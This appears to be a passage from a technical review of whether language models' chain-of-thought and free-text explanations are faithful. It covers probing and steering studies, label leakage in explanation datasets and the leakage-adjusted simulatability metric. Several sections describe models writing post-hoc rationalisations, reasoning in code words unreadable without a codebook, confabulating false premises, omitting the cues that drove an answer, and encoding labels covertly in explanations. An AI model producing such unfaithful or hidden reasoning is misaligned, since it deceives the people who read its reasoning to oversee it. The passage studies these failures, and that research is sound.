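The score is 0 if removing the reasoning makes no difference, and approaches 1 as the probability of the answer without it falls toward 0. Substantivity uses the same formula, but *q* is the probability of the answer after reasoning of the same length about an unrelated problem. Paraphrasability uses the probability after a reworded version of the reasoning and reverses the sign of the score, so a score well below 0 means the exact wording matters.

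The logarithms make these scores hard to interpret for confident models. If removing the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.90, necessity is 0.83, even though the model still strongly favours the answer without it. A larger fall, from 0.50 to 0.10, gives a necessity of only 0.54.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on models with known faults. They fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on three kinds of puzzle: making a string of 0s and 1s alternate, doing date arithmetic, and finding the largest connected region in a grid. To make one version's reasoning post-hoc, they put the correct answer in each prompt and trained the model to write out the usual reasoning anyway. They trained a second version to reason in code words and a third to write reasoning about a different puzzle before giving the right answer.

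The scores mostly behaved as intended. During training, the post-hoc model's necessity score fell from its starting value, while paraphrasability detected the code words and substantivity detected the irrelevant reasoning. But when Liu and colleagues removed the post-hoc model's reasoning, they left the correct answer in the prompt. The low necessity score therefore shows that the model could copy an answer, but does not show whether the score would detect an answer that a model had worked out without writing out its reasoning.

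### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Tests on the text cannot show when a model's answer became fixed. To investigate this, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) examined activations in five instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). The four tasks, each with two possible answers, were to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether a social action is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

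Each prompt contained four worked examples with reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the final colon, just before the model began to reason. Over 500 training questions, they averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no)

The resulting probe is a direction, *w*, in the space of the model's activations. To predict the answer to a new question, the researchers measured how closely the model's activations on that question pointed along *w*. They also shuffled which option was labelled A and which B, so the probe had to detect the answer's meaning rather than its letter.

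The probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The table shows the range of scores across the five models. It also shows results from tests that removed the reasoning or replaced it with a version implying the opposite answer. Those tests used 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task.

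| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning corrupted | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | −10.4 to 11.8 | 2–14% | 52–78% | 0.988–1.000 |
| Logical deduction | −0.2 to 24.2 | 0–20% | 18–40% | 0.688–0.878 |
| Social judgement | −1.4 to 2.6 | 0–2% | 10–38% | 0.993–0.998 |
| Sports | 7.4 to 11.2 | 10–52% | 16–54% | 0.808–0.961 |

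The probe's AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. Cox and colleagues conclude that on this task the models work out the answer while they write.

The anachronism results show that removing a model's reasoning and corrupting it test different things. The models rarely needed their reasoning to spot an anachronism, but they usually followed reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as one that forms early but can still be overridden. A model that follows corrupted reasoning may therefore not have relied on its own.

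The results for logical deduction are harder to reconcile, because the probe predicted answers poorly, yet removing the reasoning changed few answers. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it changed none of the 50. One reason may be that the worked examples stayed in the prompt when the reasoning was removed, which Cox and colleagues think made the questions easier. The probe may also have been too simple to detect an answer stored in a more complicated form. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary linear probes did little better than chance on two much larger models, while a probe that combined activations from the whole text so far could predict the answer.

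An accurate probe isn't conclusive either, because an answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it. A teacher can predict most of a good student's answers before the student has read the exam. To show that the model uses the information the probe finds, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing the answer from the inside

Cox and colleagues steered the model by adding multiples of *w* to its activations while it wrote. On questions it had answered correctly, they steered it towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they steered it equally strongly in random directions at right angles to *w*.

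Pushing along *w* changed more answers than random pushes did in every combination of model and task. Random pushes also changed many answers, but the share levelled off at around 50%, as one would expect if the model had started guessing. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less. At high strengths, the models often produced no readable answer.

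The reasoning frequently changed to suit the new answer. One model normally answered "no", with a true reason, when asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the model produces a false premise and the wrong answer follows from it. They also describe non-entailment, in which the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow from them. For example, a steered model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then classified the statement "Limes is the cheapest" as implausible.

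In a random sample of 200 steered texts, the language model GPT-5-mini labelled 47 as confabulation (a false premise), 40 as non-entailment (a conclusion that didn't follow), 108 as both, and five as sound. When it judged the same 200 again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same.

Cox and colleagues argue that the model is still reasoning competently when it confabulates, since it has to choose falsehoods that support the new answer. This is reasonable for the 47 cases of confabulation, but most of the sample was muddled in a way that looks more like damage, and the muddled share grew as the intervention got stronger.

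Confabulation is also consistent with the reasoning causing the answer. Steering might make the model write that Messi plays basketball, and the model might then answer "yes" because of that sentence. Non-entailment is better evidence that the answer did not depend on the reasoning. But Cox and colleagues were still steering when the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards "yes" or "no". They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the answer as a future test. Their results show that a direction present before the reasoning can influence the answer, but not that the reasoning had no effect.

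Reasoning models may behave differently. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, the probe was much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed only slightly more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the written reasoning.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did steer two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. A probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for each model on each of two benchmarks. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether it pushed the model towards or away from calling a tool. Steering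 with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it cannot play music. When steered towards a tool call, it notes the same problem, then reasons that the right action must be to set the volume to 100. Two language models classified the reasoning in such cases. On one benchmark, they gave the same classification for 58 decisions that steering had changed to a tool call. In 53 of these, they found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call. Steering it away from tool calls mostly produced long hesitation.

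The contrast with GPT-OSS 20B may be partly technical. Esakkiraja and colleagues left that model out of their steering experiments because they thought its architecture required a different method. They also steered throughout the reasoning and the reply, so it is unclear in their results too which route the influence took.

### Whether an explanation written afterwards can be faithful

An explanation that comes after the answer can't have caused it, but it may still describe what did. Someone who took an umbrella because of the forecast can truthfully say so an hour later. Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that reasoning can affect the answer and still be unfaithful.

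Lewis-Lim and colleagues found examples of each. They added cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and examined cases where the cue changed the answer. On hard science questions, QwQ-32B was typically confident in the suggested answer before it began to reason, and its confidence barely changed, even when its reasoning cited the cue as grounds for the answer. On CommonsenseQA, a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters became more confident in the suggested answer as it reasoned, so the reasoning apparently influenced the answer, although it never mentioned the cue.

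*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they held a strong belief beforehand, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when the belief was weak. This suggests that rationalising and unfaithfulness are different things, since otherwise they should have appeared on the same questions.

For models that write the answer first, the noise and word-removal tests that Wiegreffe and colleagues ran on T5 check whether the answer and explanation are at least connected. In the noise test, which they call robustness equivalence, if the answer and explanation degraded at very different levels of noise, the processes behind them couldn't be closely linked.

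On the hamburger question from CoS-E, T5 answered "have fun" and gave a reasonable explanation up to a noise variance of 15. At 20, it gave a garbled answer and the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the three-choice CoS-E questions, accuracy likewise dropped most sharply between 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20.

The quality score then rose, although the explanations were getting worse. The score depends on a second model's accuracy. A bad explanation could mislead that model, but it probably ignored complete gibberish, so gibberish scored better. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore treated all results beyond the score's low point as unstable.

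The word-removal test, feature importance agreement, first ranks the input words by importance. If *xᵢ* is the list of numbers representing word *i*, and *ℓ* is the score the model gives its chosen answer, then

importance of word *i* = ‖∂*ℓ*/∂*xᵢ*‖₁

An input word's importance for the answer is the total amount, ignoring signs, that the answer's score would change if each number representing the word changed slightly. Summing the same calculation over the words of the explanation gives the input word's importance for the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most for the answer, retrained the model on the masked text, and checked the explanations. They also masked the words that mattered most for the explanation and checked the answers. Masking important words did extra damage in both tests and on all three datasets.

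A faithful explanation has to pass tests like these, because whatever disrupts the process behind the answer should also affect an accurate account of that process. But an unfaithful explanation can pass them too. Suppose a model answers "park" only because it associates frisbees with parks, and then explains that parks have room for throwing things. The answer and the explanation both depend on the word "frisbee", and enough noise will ruin both, so the explanation can pass even though it leaves out the association that produced the answer.

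T5 writes its answer first, so a garbled answer may directly spoil the explanation. The two would then fail together even if the model had no shared reasons behind them.

### When the model needs its reasoning

The strongest evidence that reasoning is not just rationalisation is that the model cannot get the answer without it. Liu and colleagues chose their puzzles with this in mind. On the puzzle about alternating 0s and 1s, Qwen3-4B was right 18% of the time without reasoning and 100% with it. At most 18% of those correct answers could have been available beforehand, so something the model did while writing must have contributed to the rest.

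Boppana and colleagues saw the difference between easy and hard questions inside DeepSeek-R1 671B and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, they compared how well a probe could predict the final answer with how well another language model could predict it from the text alone. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions, the probe's predictions were much better early in the reasoning. In 215 of 522 responses, its confidence in DeepSeek-R1's answer was at least 90% from the first step to the last. On a question about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four choices three times, but the probe's confidence in the model's answer hardly changed.

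On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved gradually, along with the reader of the text. Boppana and colleagues measured the average gap between the two rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on the exam questions and 0.227 on the science questions, so on hard questions its text still lagged somewhat behind its internal state.

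Corruption tests support the same conclusion. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, removed the steps after it, and had the model continue from there. With Gemma 2 9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The last figure is probably too high. In a random sample checked by two people, the rates were 0%, 15% and 24%, which differ less but fall in the same order.

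The researchers used different kinds of error on the maths problems and the other sets, which could explain some of the difference in results, so they also made comparisons that avoided this problem. Changing numbers in hard, multi-step arithmetic led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% for school maths. Adding misleading statements to the same kind of arithmetic did so only 18.6% of the time, so the type of error matters as well. The clearest comparison is between subjects within the exam questions, which share a format. The rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts".

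How hard a question is depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed errors more often on each. Boppana and colleagues could predict larger models' final answers to exam questions earlier than smaller models', and Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of their tasks. A model's successor may be able to answer a question without working through the steps the earlier model needed, yet still write out much the same steps.

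A model may need its reasoning even when the words in it don't have their ordinary meaning. When Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy was no better than with no reasoning, and rewording the reasoning made little difference. The benefit in that model seems to have come from what the sentences said. The code-word model that Liu and colleagues trained also used its reasoning to reach correct answers, but it replaced numbers and key terms with unrelated words, so a reader without the codebook could not follow it.

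## How an explanation gives away its label

Label leakage is almost the opposite of reasoning in code words, because the reader can get the answer from the explanation without following any reason for it.

### Wording that reveals the answer

The simplest way to leak an answer is to state it. One StrategyQA explanation gives three facts about people and horses to support the answer that Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and Jiang and colleagues made a leaking version by adding "The answer is True." *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) gives a messier example from a real annotator. For a CoS-E question about where to find a cheap book, the answer is "discount store" and the whole explanation is "discount shop retail shop".

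Other annotators turned the question into a statement. One CoS-E question is about what you are waiting alongside in a reception area. The answer is "people", and the explanation repeats the question with "people" in place of "what". It gives no reason to choose people over the other options, which include a chair and a motel.

In e-SNLI, the same three labels apply to every pair of sentences, so an explanation can reveal the label without naming it. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman standing behind a child in a swing, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The label is neutral, and the annotator wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." This is a fair reason, but "does not imply" would suggest "neutral" even to someone who saw only those three words.

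Camburu and colleagues noticed that some annotators relied on templates. These annotators wrote that the first sentence "doesn't mean" the second for neutral pairs, that it "implies" the second for entailment, and that it can only be one or the other for contradiction. Camburu and colleagues replaced the 11% of explanations that were fewer than ten edits away from a template with new ones because they were uninformative, but better explanations that used the same phrases stayed in the dataset. The collection form may also have tied wording to labels, because workers had to use at least half of the words they highlighted, and for neutral pairs they could highlight words only in the second sentence.

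An explanation can also leak the label by ruling out the other choices. The ECQA explanation for the reception question says that you can't wait along with a motel, hotel, chair or hospital. Even without everything it says about people, a reader with the list of choices could pick the only one left.

Even the order of the sentences can leak the answer. Sun and colleagues found that ECQA explanations always discuss the correct choice first. They trained a T5 model with explanations for 5% of the questions. When the test questions came with explanations, the model answered 93.9% of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 76.7% when they shuffled the sentences within each test explanation.

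### Revealing the answer by choosing what to mention

An explanation can leak its label even when none of its words point to the answer, if the writer mentions different things for different answers. Researchers have studied this mostly in feature selection, where the explanation is a set of words or pixels highlighted in the input. One model, the selector, chooses the highlights, and another, the predictor, classifies the input from the highlights alone. Developers often train the two together and reward them for accurate predictions and few highlights.

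A selector that highlights part of a text and a predictor that classifies the text from that part can end up using the highlights as a code for the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) both describe a selector that highlights a full stop for one class and a comma for the other. The predictor can classify every text from the punctuation mark, but the user learns nothing about why the text belongs to that class.

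The words "the" and "a" would work just as well. Suppose that half of a set of film reviews are positive and that every review contains both words. The selector reads the whole review, then highlights "the" if it judges the review positive and "a" if it judges it negative. It is right 90% of the time for each class. Knowing only that a review contains "the" is no help, since they all do:

p(positive | "the") = 0.5

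But if you also know that this selector chose "the", you can work out that the review is probably positive:

p(positive | "the", selector chose "the") = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turned this comparison into a definition. A selector has no label leakage if, for every selection it can make and every label *y*,

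p(*y* | selected content) = p(*y* | selected content, selector chose it)

A selection leaks if knowing that the selector chose it changes the probability of a label beyond what the selected content supports. In the example, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A selector that highlighted "the" in every review would not leak, although its highlights would be useless.

An explanation can leak the label even when the content it selects is meaningful. In an example from Oosterhuis and colleagues, the input is two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. The selector shows the first number if both are 1, the second if exactly one of them is 1, and neither if both are 0. On its own, a first number of 1 leaves the sum equally likely to be 1 or 2, but someone who knows the selector's rule can be certain that it is 2. Every number shown is accurate and relevant,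 yet the selector reveals the sum in all four cases while showing an average of 0.75 numbers per case.

Oosterhuis and colleagues also define feature leakage, in which a selection reveals something about the parts of the input it leaves out. They prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the selected content. If the same condition applied to sentences, anyone who chose facts to suit a known answer would violate it. "Parks have a lot of open grass" is true whatever the answer to the frisbee question, but an annotator would be much more likely to write it if the answer were "park".

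Trained systems do encode labels in their explanations. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) used an existing method to train a selector, which highlighted a single pixel in each image of a handwritten digit, and a predictor, which identified the digit from that pixel alone. The predictor was right 96% of the time, because the selector classified the image itself and encoded the digit in its choice of pixel.

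In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict systems' decisions from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. On film reviews, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, they reached 69.1% for one system and 54.2% for another, whose selector and predictor were trained separately. They use the term "Trojan explanation" for an explanation that carries information in a way its user would not expect. They note that their results do not prove that the predictors used the positions.

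A selector can also convey information through what it leaves out. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, describe a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales in cold weather, and on coffee and iced drink sales in warm weather. The temperature always matters, but a selector can replace it with a zero on every warm day. The predictor then learns that zero means warm, and the user never finds out that temperature mattered. They instead replace hidden values with random ones from the data, so that the predictor cannot easily tell what is missing.

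Jethani and colleagues address this by judging the highlights with a separate model trained only on randomly masked inputs. This model was not trained on the selector's choices, so it cannot have learned the code. The method has no obvious equivalent for free text, because pixels can be masked at random but it's hard to say what a random explanation of the frisbee question would be.

### Why knowing the answer invites leakage

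Someone who has to defend an answer will look for points in its favour and leave out points against it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, analyse this problem in methods that highlight the most important parts of an input. They imagine a patient whose chance of readmission, based on the full hospital discharge summary, is 55%. If the highlights omit "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%.

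An explanation method that is given the true label can provably select parts of the input that predict this label better, on average, than the whole input does. A method given only the input cannot do this, so the extra information must have come from the label. Widely used methods also produced this effect on clinical data.

If the method explains the model's output, *ŷ*, instead of the gold label, its highlights cannot add any information about the true label on average, because *ŷ* depends only on the input. In particular cases, they can still make *ŷ* look more likely than it is. If a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52% and the highlights support only the prediction of death, a doctor who reads nothing else may miss the reassuring parts of the notes. Human annotators see the gold label and explain that, while models that answer first usually explain their own output.

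*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives its selector the predicted label and warns that this makes codes easier to invent, because once the prediction is accurate, the selector only has to pass it on. To discourage this, a third model tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out, which it can do only if those words contain real evidence.

Withholding the answer does not prevent leakage. In the single-pixel experiment, the selector received only the image, and its choice of pixel still leaked the label. Free-text explanations also leak when a model writes them before answering. Sun and colleagues trained T5 models to write explanations from only the question and choices. For 120 questions, human raters judged that 40.8% of the explanations from a model trained on CoS-E leaked the correct answer, as did 64.2% of those from a model trained on ECQA. For human explanations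 of the same questions, the rates were 51.7% for CoS-E and 89.2% for ECQA.

This fits Kumar and Talukdar's argument that an explainer has to infer the answer before explaining it. The figures for the models may be too low because raters were not looking for explanations that gave away a wrong answer.

### How often human explanations leak

Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if a simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. Their trained T5 simulator could do this for about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI. The e-SNLI figure is close to what Camburu and colleagues got with their classifier. Sun and colleagues gave people the explanation and the answer choices but not the question, and let them reply "cannot tell".

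| Human explanations | Who predicted the answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Trained classifier | 96.83% |
| e-SNLI | Trained T5 simulator | about 97% |
| CoS-E, three choices | Trained T5 simulator | about 85% |
| CoS-E, five choices | People | 43% |
| ECQA, five choices | People | 78% |

Some of the simulator's correct predictions must be lucky guesses. If it guessed at random among three options whenever an explanation didn't reveal the answer, the true leakage rates would be roughly 78% for CoS-E and 96% for e-SNLI. But the simulator, T5, also missed leaks that people noticed. When Hase and colleagues acted as simulators themselves, they agreed with T5 about leakage on 468 of their 600 examples. In 87 of the other 132, they could recover the answer but T5 could not.

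The gap between 85% and 43% on CoS-E has several likely causes. The later, five-choice version is lower quality, and Hase and colleagues note that about 20% of its explanations are stock phrases unrelated to the question. People could also decline to guess and, unlike T5, had not trained on thousands of examples.

Whether an explanation leaks its label is also partly a matter of opinion. Raters in Sun and colleagues' study judged that 43.3% of the CoS-E explanations leaked in one round, and 51.7% when the study was repeated on the same 120 questions.

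### Leakage and human ratings

Human ratings might avoid the problem, since a person can recognise an empty explanation. To see what raters respond to, Hase and colleagues took 200 examples from each of CommonsenseQA and SNLI and collected five explanations for each example, one from a person and four from models. Crowd workers saw the five in random order, without knowing who had written them, and rated each from 1 to 5. The researchers then removed workers who had given high marks to explanations that contradicted the chosen answer, which left 902 of the original 1,200 responses.

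They used three facts to predict the ratings: whether the T5 simulator got the answer right from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. The last was the best predictor on both datasets. With the other two held constant, an explanation that revealed the answer by itself scored 0.21 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 higher on SNLI (p < 0.001 for both). The coefficients for the question and explanation together were 0.14 on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.07) and 0.20 on SNLI (p = 0.03).

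The effects are modest on a five-point scale, and they don't prove that leakage misled anyone. Good explanations also tend to reveal the answer, as Hase and colleagues point out, so some of the higher ratings may have been deserved. The instructions also told workers to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the question or the answer. But a high average rating could still come partly from leakage, and you couldn't tell how much from the rating alone.

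People can spot restatements when they have something to compare them with. Sun and colleagues wrote sentences that only combined the question and the answer, and paired them with human explanations for 100 questions. Participants were asked which they would use to explain the answer to someone without the background knowledge. For ECQA, they chose the human explanation 73% of the time and the restatement 9% of the time. For CoS-E, they rejected both 92% of the time. Ratings therefore probably depend a lot on whether raters are told to look for new information or only for support for the answer.

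### Leaking an answer and supporting it

In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a girl and the second a boy. The ST-RA model explained the contradiction by writing, "A girl is not a boy." Hase and colleagues classify this explanation as leaking the label, because both T5 and a human simulator could infer the label from it. It is also a good reason for the label, and it would be hard to remove the leak without removing the reason.

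Every correction for leakage faces the difficulty that a good argument should also let the reader infer the answer. If a simulator can recover the answer with certainty from both a proof and a bare restatement of the answer, we can't use its success to distinguish the two.

The definition from feature selection doesn't settle the matter either. It compares what a selection reveals with what its content supports. This works for highlights because they come from the input, which does not normally contain the answer, but a written explanation can contain it. If "A frisbee in play is likely to be in the air" is true, its content completely supports the answer "air", so the definition would find no leakage even though the sentence plainly restates the answer.

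Sun and colleagues tried to separate the two properties. One of the researchers sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand, according to whether they leaked the answer and whether they added background knowledge. The last column gives the accuracy of a T5 model that saw explanations with 5% of its training questions and all of its test questions.

| Type of explanation | Share | Example | T5 accuracy |
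|---|---|---|---|
| Adds knowledge, does not leak | 4.8% | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" | 59.9% |
| Adds knowledge and leaks | 6.7% | "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" | 87.4% |
| Leaks, adds no knowledge | 44.8% | "discount shop retail shop" | 89.0% |
| Neither | 43.7% | "This word is most relevant" | 54.7% |

With no explanations, the same T5 scored 53.8% across all the questions. Explanations that leaked the label raised its accuracy to almost 90%, whether or not they added knowledge. Explanations that added knowledge without leaking the label helped much less, but there were only 59 of them.

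Discarding every leaking explanation would therefore leave very little worth reading, and the boundary between explanations that leak and those that don't is uncertain anyway. The first example in the table explains the answer "full of air", and no other choice mentions air, so someone who saw only the explanation and the choices might well guess correctly.

Hiding the label names does not solve the problem. Poché and colleagues also ran their tests with the classes renamed "Class_0" and so on. As a baseline, they explained each example the simulator studied by naming its real class, so "Class_0" appeared alongside "surgeon". This baseline contains no information about how the classifier works, but it scored higher than every other concept-based method. The researchers warn that synonyms would also reveal the classes. An accurate explanation could do the same, since a classifier that recognises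 surgeons by words about operations is difficult to describe without revealing that the class is surgeons.

Hase and colleagues say that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, and Sun and colleagues think it is natural for an explanation to lead to the correct answer. But Jiang and colleagues argue that, to deserve credit, an explanation has to support its answer through some mechanism, such as a chain of deductions, and that a measure should score only what remains after the leaking part is removed. They accept that this part is usually entangled with the rest.

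A correction can therefore wrongly penalise "A girl is not a boy" for being conclusive, or wrongly reward an empty explanation whose leak is too subtle for it to detect. To avoid both errors, it has to test more than whether the answer can be recovered from the explanation, such as whether the explanation adds anything to a bare restatement or helps someone predict the model's answer to a different question.

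## Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), which Hase and colleagues introduced in 2020, was the first measure of free-text explanations to correct for label leakage. The plain accuracy gain counts every extra answer the simulator gets right, including answers it can read off the explanation. To calculate LAS, researchers group the explanations by whether they reveal the answer, calculate the gain for each group, and average the two results. The simulator tries to predict the model output *ŷ* or, if people wrote the explanations, the label they were explaining.

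### Deriving the score

Hase and colleagues start from a causal diagram in which three things influence whether the simulator predicts *ŷ* correctly: the input *x*, the meaning of the explanation, and any leak of *ŷ* in the explanation. They want to measure only the influence of the meaning, so they need a way to remove the other two.

To remove the influence of the input, they compare predictions made with and without the explanation. Write 1[*ŷ* | *x*, *e*] for a number that is 1 if the simulator is right when it has both the input and the explanation, and 0 if it is wrong. Write 1[*ŷ* | *x*] for the same thing with the input alone. The effect of the explanation on one item is then

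effect = 1[*ŷ* | *x*, *e*] − 1[*ŷ* | *x*]

The effect is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it turns a right prediction into a wrong one, and 0 if it makes no difference. The average effect over all items is the plain accuracy gain.

One CommonsenseQA question asks when people buy more products. The label is "economic boom", but the human explanation is only "being able to use", which repeats one of the wrong choices. T5 predicted the label from the question alone but not with the explanation added, so the effect is −1. Another question asks where John found an old water hose near his car. The ST-RA model's explanation for its answer was that a garage is the only place to find old water hoses. This is false, but it helped T5 predict the answer, so the effect is 1.

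The explanation about the garage also leaks, because T5 could predict the answer from it without the question. An indicator, *k*, records this for each item:

*k* = 1[*ŷ* | *e*]

An explanation counts as leaking if *k* is 1 and as non-leaking if *k* is 0. The score is the unweighted mean of the average effects in the two groups:

LAS₁ = average effect over the items with *k* = 1

LAS₀ = average effect over the items with *k* = 0

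LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Every item in a group has the same value of *k*, so differences in *k* cannot explain the effect within that group. This is supposed to block the arrow from leakage to the simulator's success in the diagram. Hase and colleagues give each group equal weight in the average, because otherwise the larger group, usually the leaking one, would dominate the score.

### Training the simulator

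A single T5 with 220 million parameters predicts from *x* and *e* together, from *x* alone, and from *e* alone. It learns from the outputs of the model it simulates. If every training example includes the explanation, T5 relies too heavily on explanations and does worse on questions alone than a T5 trained only on questions.

A simulator that depends on explanations would distort the score if it predicted poorly without them. Suppose a good simulator can predict 70% of the outputs from the questions alone, but the dependent one predicts only 60%. The explanations would then get 10 points of credit for making up for a weakness they caused.

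To prevent this, Hase and colleagues removed either the whole question or the whole explanation from a random share of the training examples in each batch. For SNLI, they used weights of 40% for complete examples, 40% for questions alone and 20% for explanations alone. For CommonsenseQA, the weights were 50%, 50% and zero. The CommonsenseQA simulator was therefore used to detect leakage from explanations alone without having been trained on them, which may be one reason T5 failed to detect some leaks that people noticed.

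### A worked example

Suppose a model explains its answers to 1,000 questions, and the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone for 900 of them. The table shows how many answers the simulator predicts correctly with and without the explanations.

| Group | Items | Right with explanation | Right without | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 890 | 700 | +21.1 |
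| Non-leaking | 100 | 55 | 65 | −10.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 945 | 765 | +18.0 |

The plain gain is 18 points, but LAS is (21.1 − 10.0) / 2, or 5.6. Unlike the plain gain, the correction reveals that the explanations tend to mislead the simulator when they do not give the answer away.

The adjustment comes entirely from weighting the groups equally. If we weighted them by size instead, we would get 0.9 × 21.1 − 0.1 × 10.0, which is 18.0 again, because weighting group averages by size always gives the overall average. LAS can therefore be read as the gain we would expect if half of the explanations leaked and the effects within the groups stayed the same.

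Equal weighting also makes each non-leaking item count nine times as much as each leaking one. One more correct prediction adds 0.5 points to LAS if the explanation is non-leaking, but less than 0.06 if it leaks.

### The scores of the T5 models

Hase and colleagues used LAS to compare the four designs described earlier, all built on T5. RE stands for reasoning and RA for rationalising. ST (serial-task) means that a separate model reads the explanations before answering, and MT (multi-task) means that one model both answers and explains. The table gives LAS in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, followed by the simulator's accuracy when given both the question and the explanation.

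| Source of explanations | LAS: SNLI | LAS: CommonsenseQA | Accuracy: SNLI | Accuracy: CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 98.36% | 90.11% |
| ST-RA | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 99.84% | 88.53% |
| ST-RE | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 93.87% | 82.21% |
| MT-RA | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 99.97% | 92.31% |
| MT-RE | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 93.72% | 81.05% |

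ST-RA scored about as well as people on both datasets. BLEU, which measures resemblance to human wording, differed little between the four designs on SNLI, ranging from 19.4 to 21.0. LAS scores for SNLI and CommonsenseQA are not comparable, because they depend on how easily the simulator can guess the answers without an explanation.

LAS can differ greatly from the simulator's accuracy, as MT-RA's results on SNLI show. With MT-RA's explanations, the simulator was wrong on only about three of the 9,824 test items, but LAS was 4.34. The interval around that score runs from 0.2 to 8.5, so MT-RA may have been almost useless by this measure or much better than people. On the development set, the simulator's accuracy was 99.92% and LAS was 2.70 ± 8.59. The intervals are wide because the very few explanations that didn't leak the label determine half of the score.

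Retraining everything with two other random seeds also changed the scores. MT-RE's score on SNLI was −15.83 in the main experiment but −5.55 and −4.66 in the repeats, and the score for human explanations ranged from 1.68 to 5.34. But the rationalising model scored higher than its reasoning counterpart in all twelve comparisons across two designs, two datasets and three seeds.

### Why the rationalising models scored higher

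MT-RE lost most of its points in the non-leaking group, where its explanations tended to mislead the simulator. It generates its explanation without access to its own answer, so the two can disagree. If it answers "park" to the frisbee question but its explanation supports "air", the explanation can have an effect of −1. That explanation also counts as non-leaking, because nobody could infer "park" from it. Explanations that contradict the answer therefore tend to fall in the non-leaking group, and equal weighting magnifies their influence. MT-RA has access to its answer when it generates the explanation, so it should contradict itself less often.

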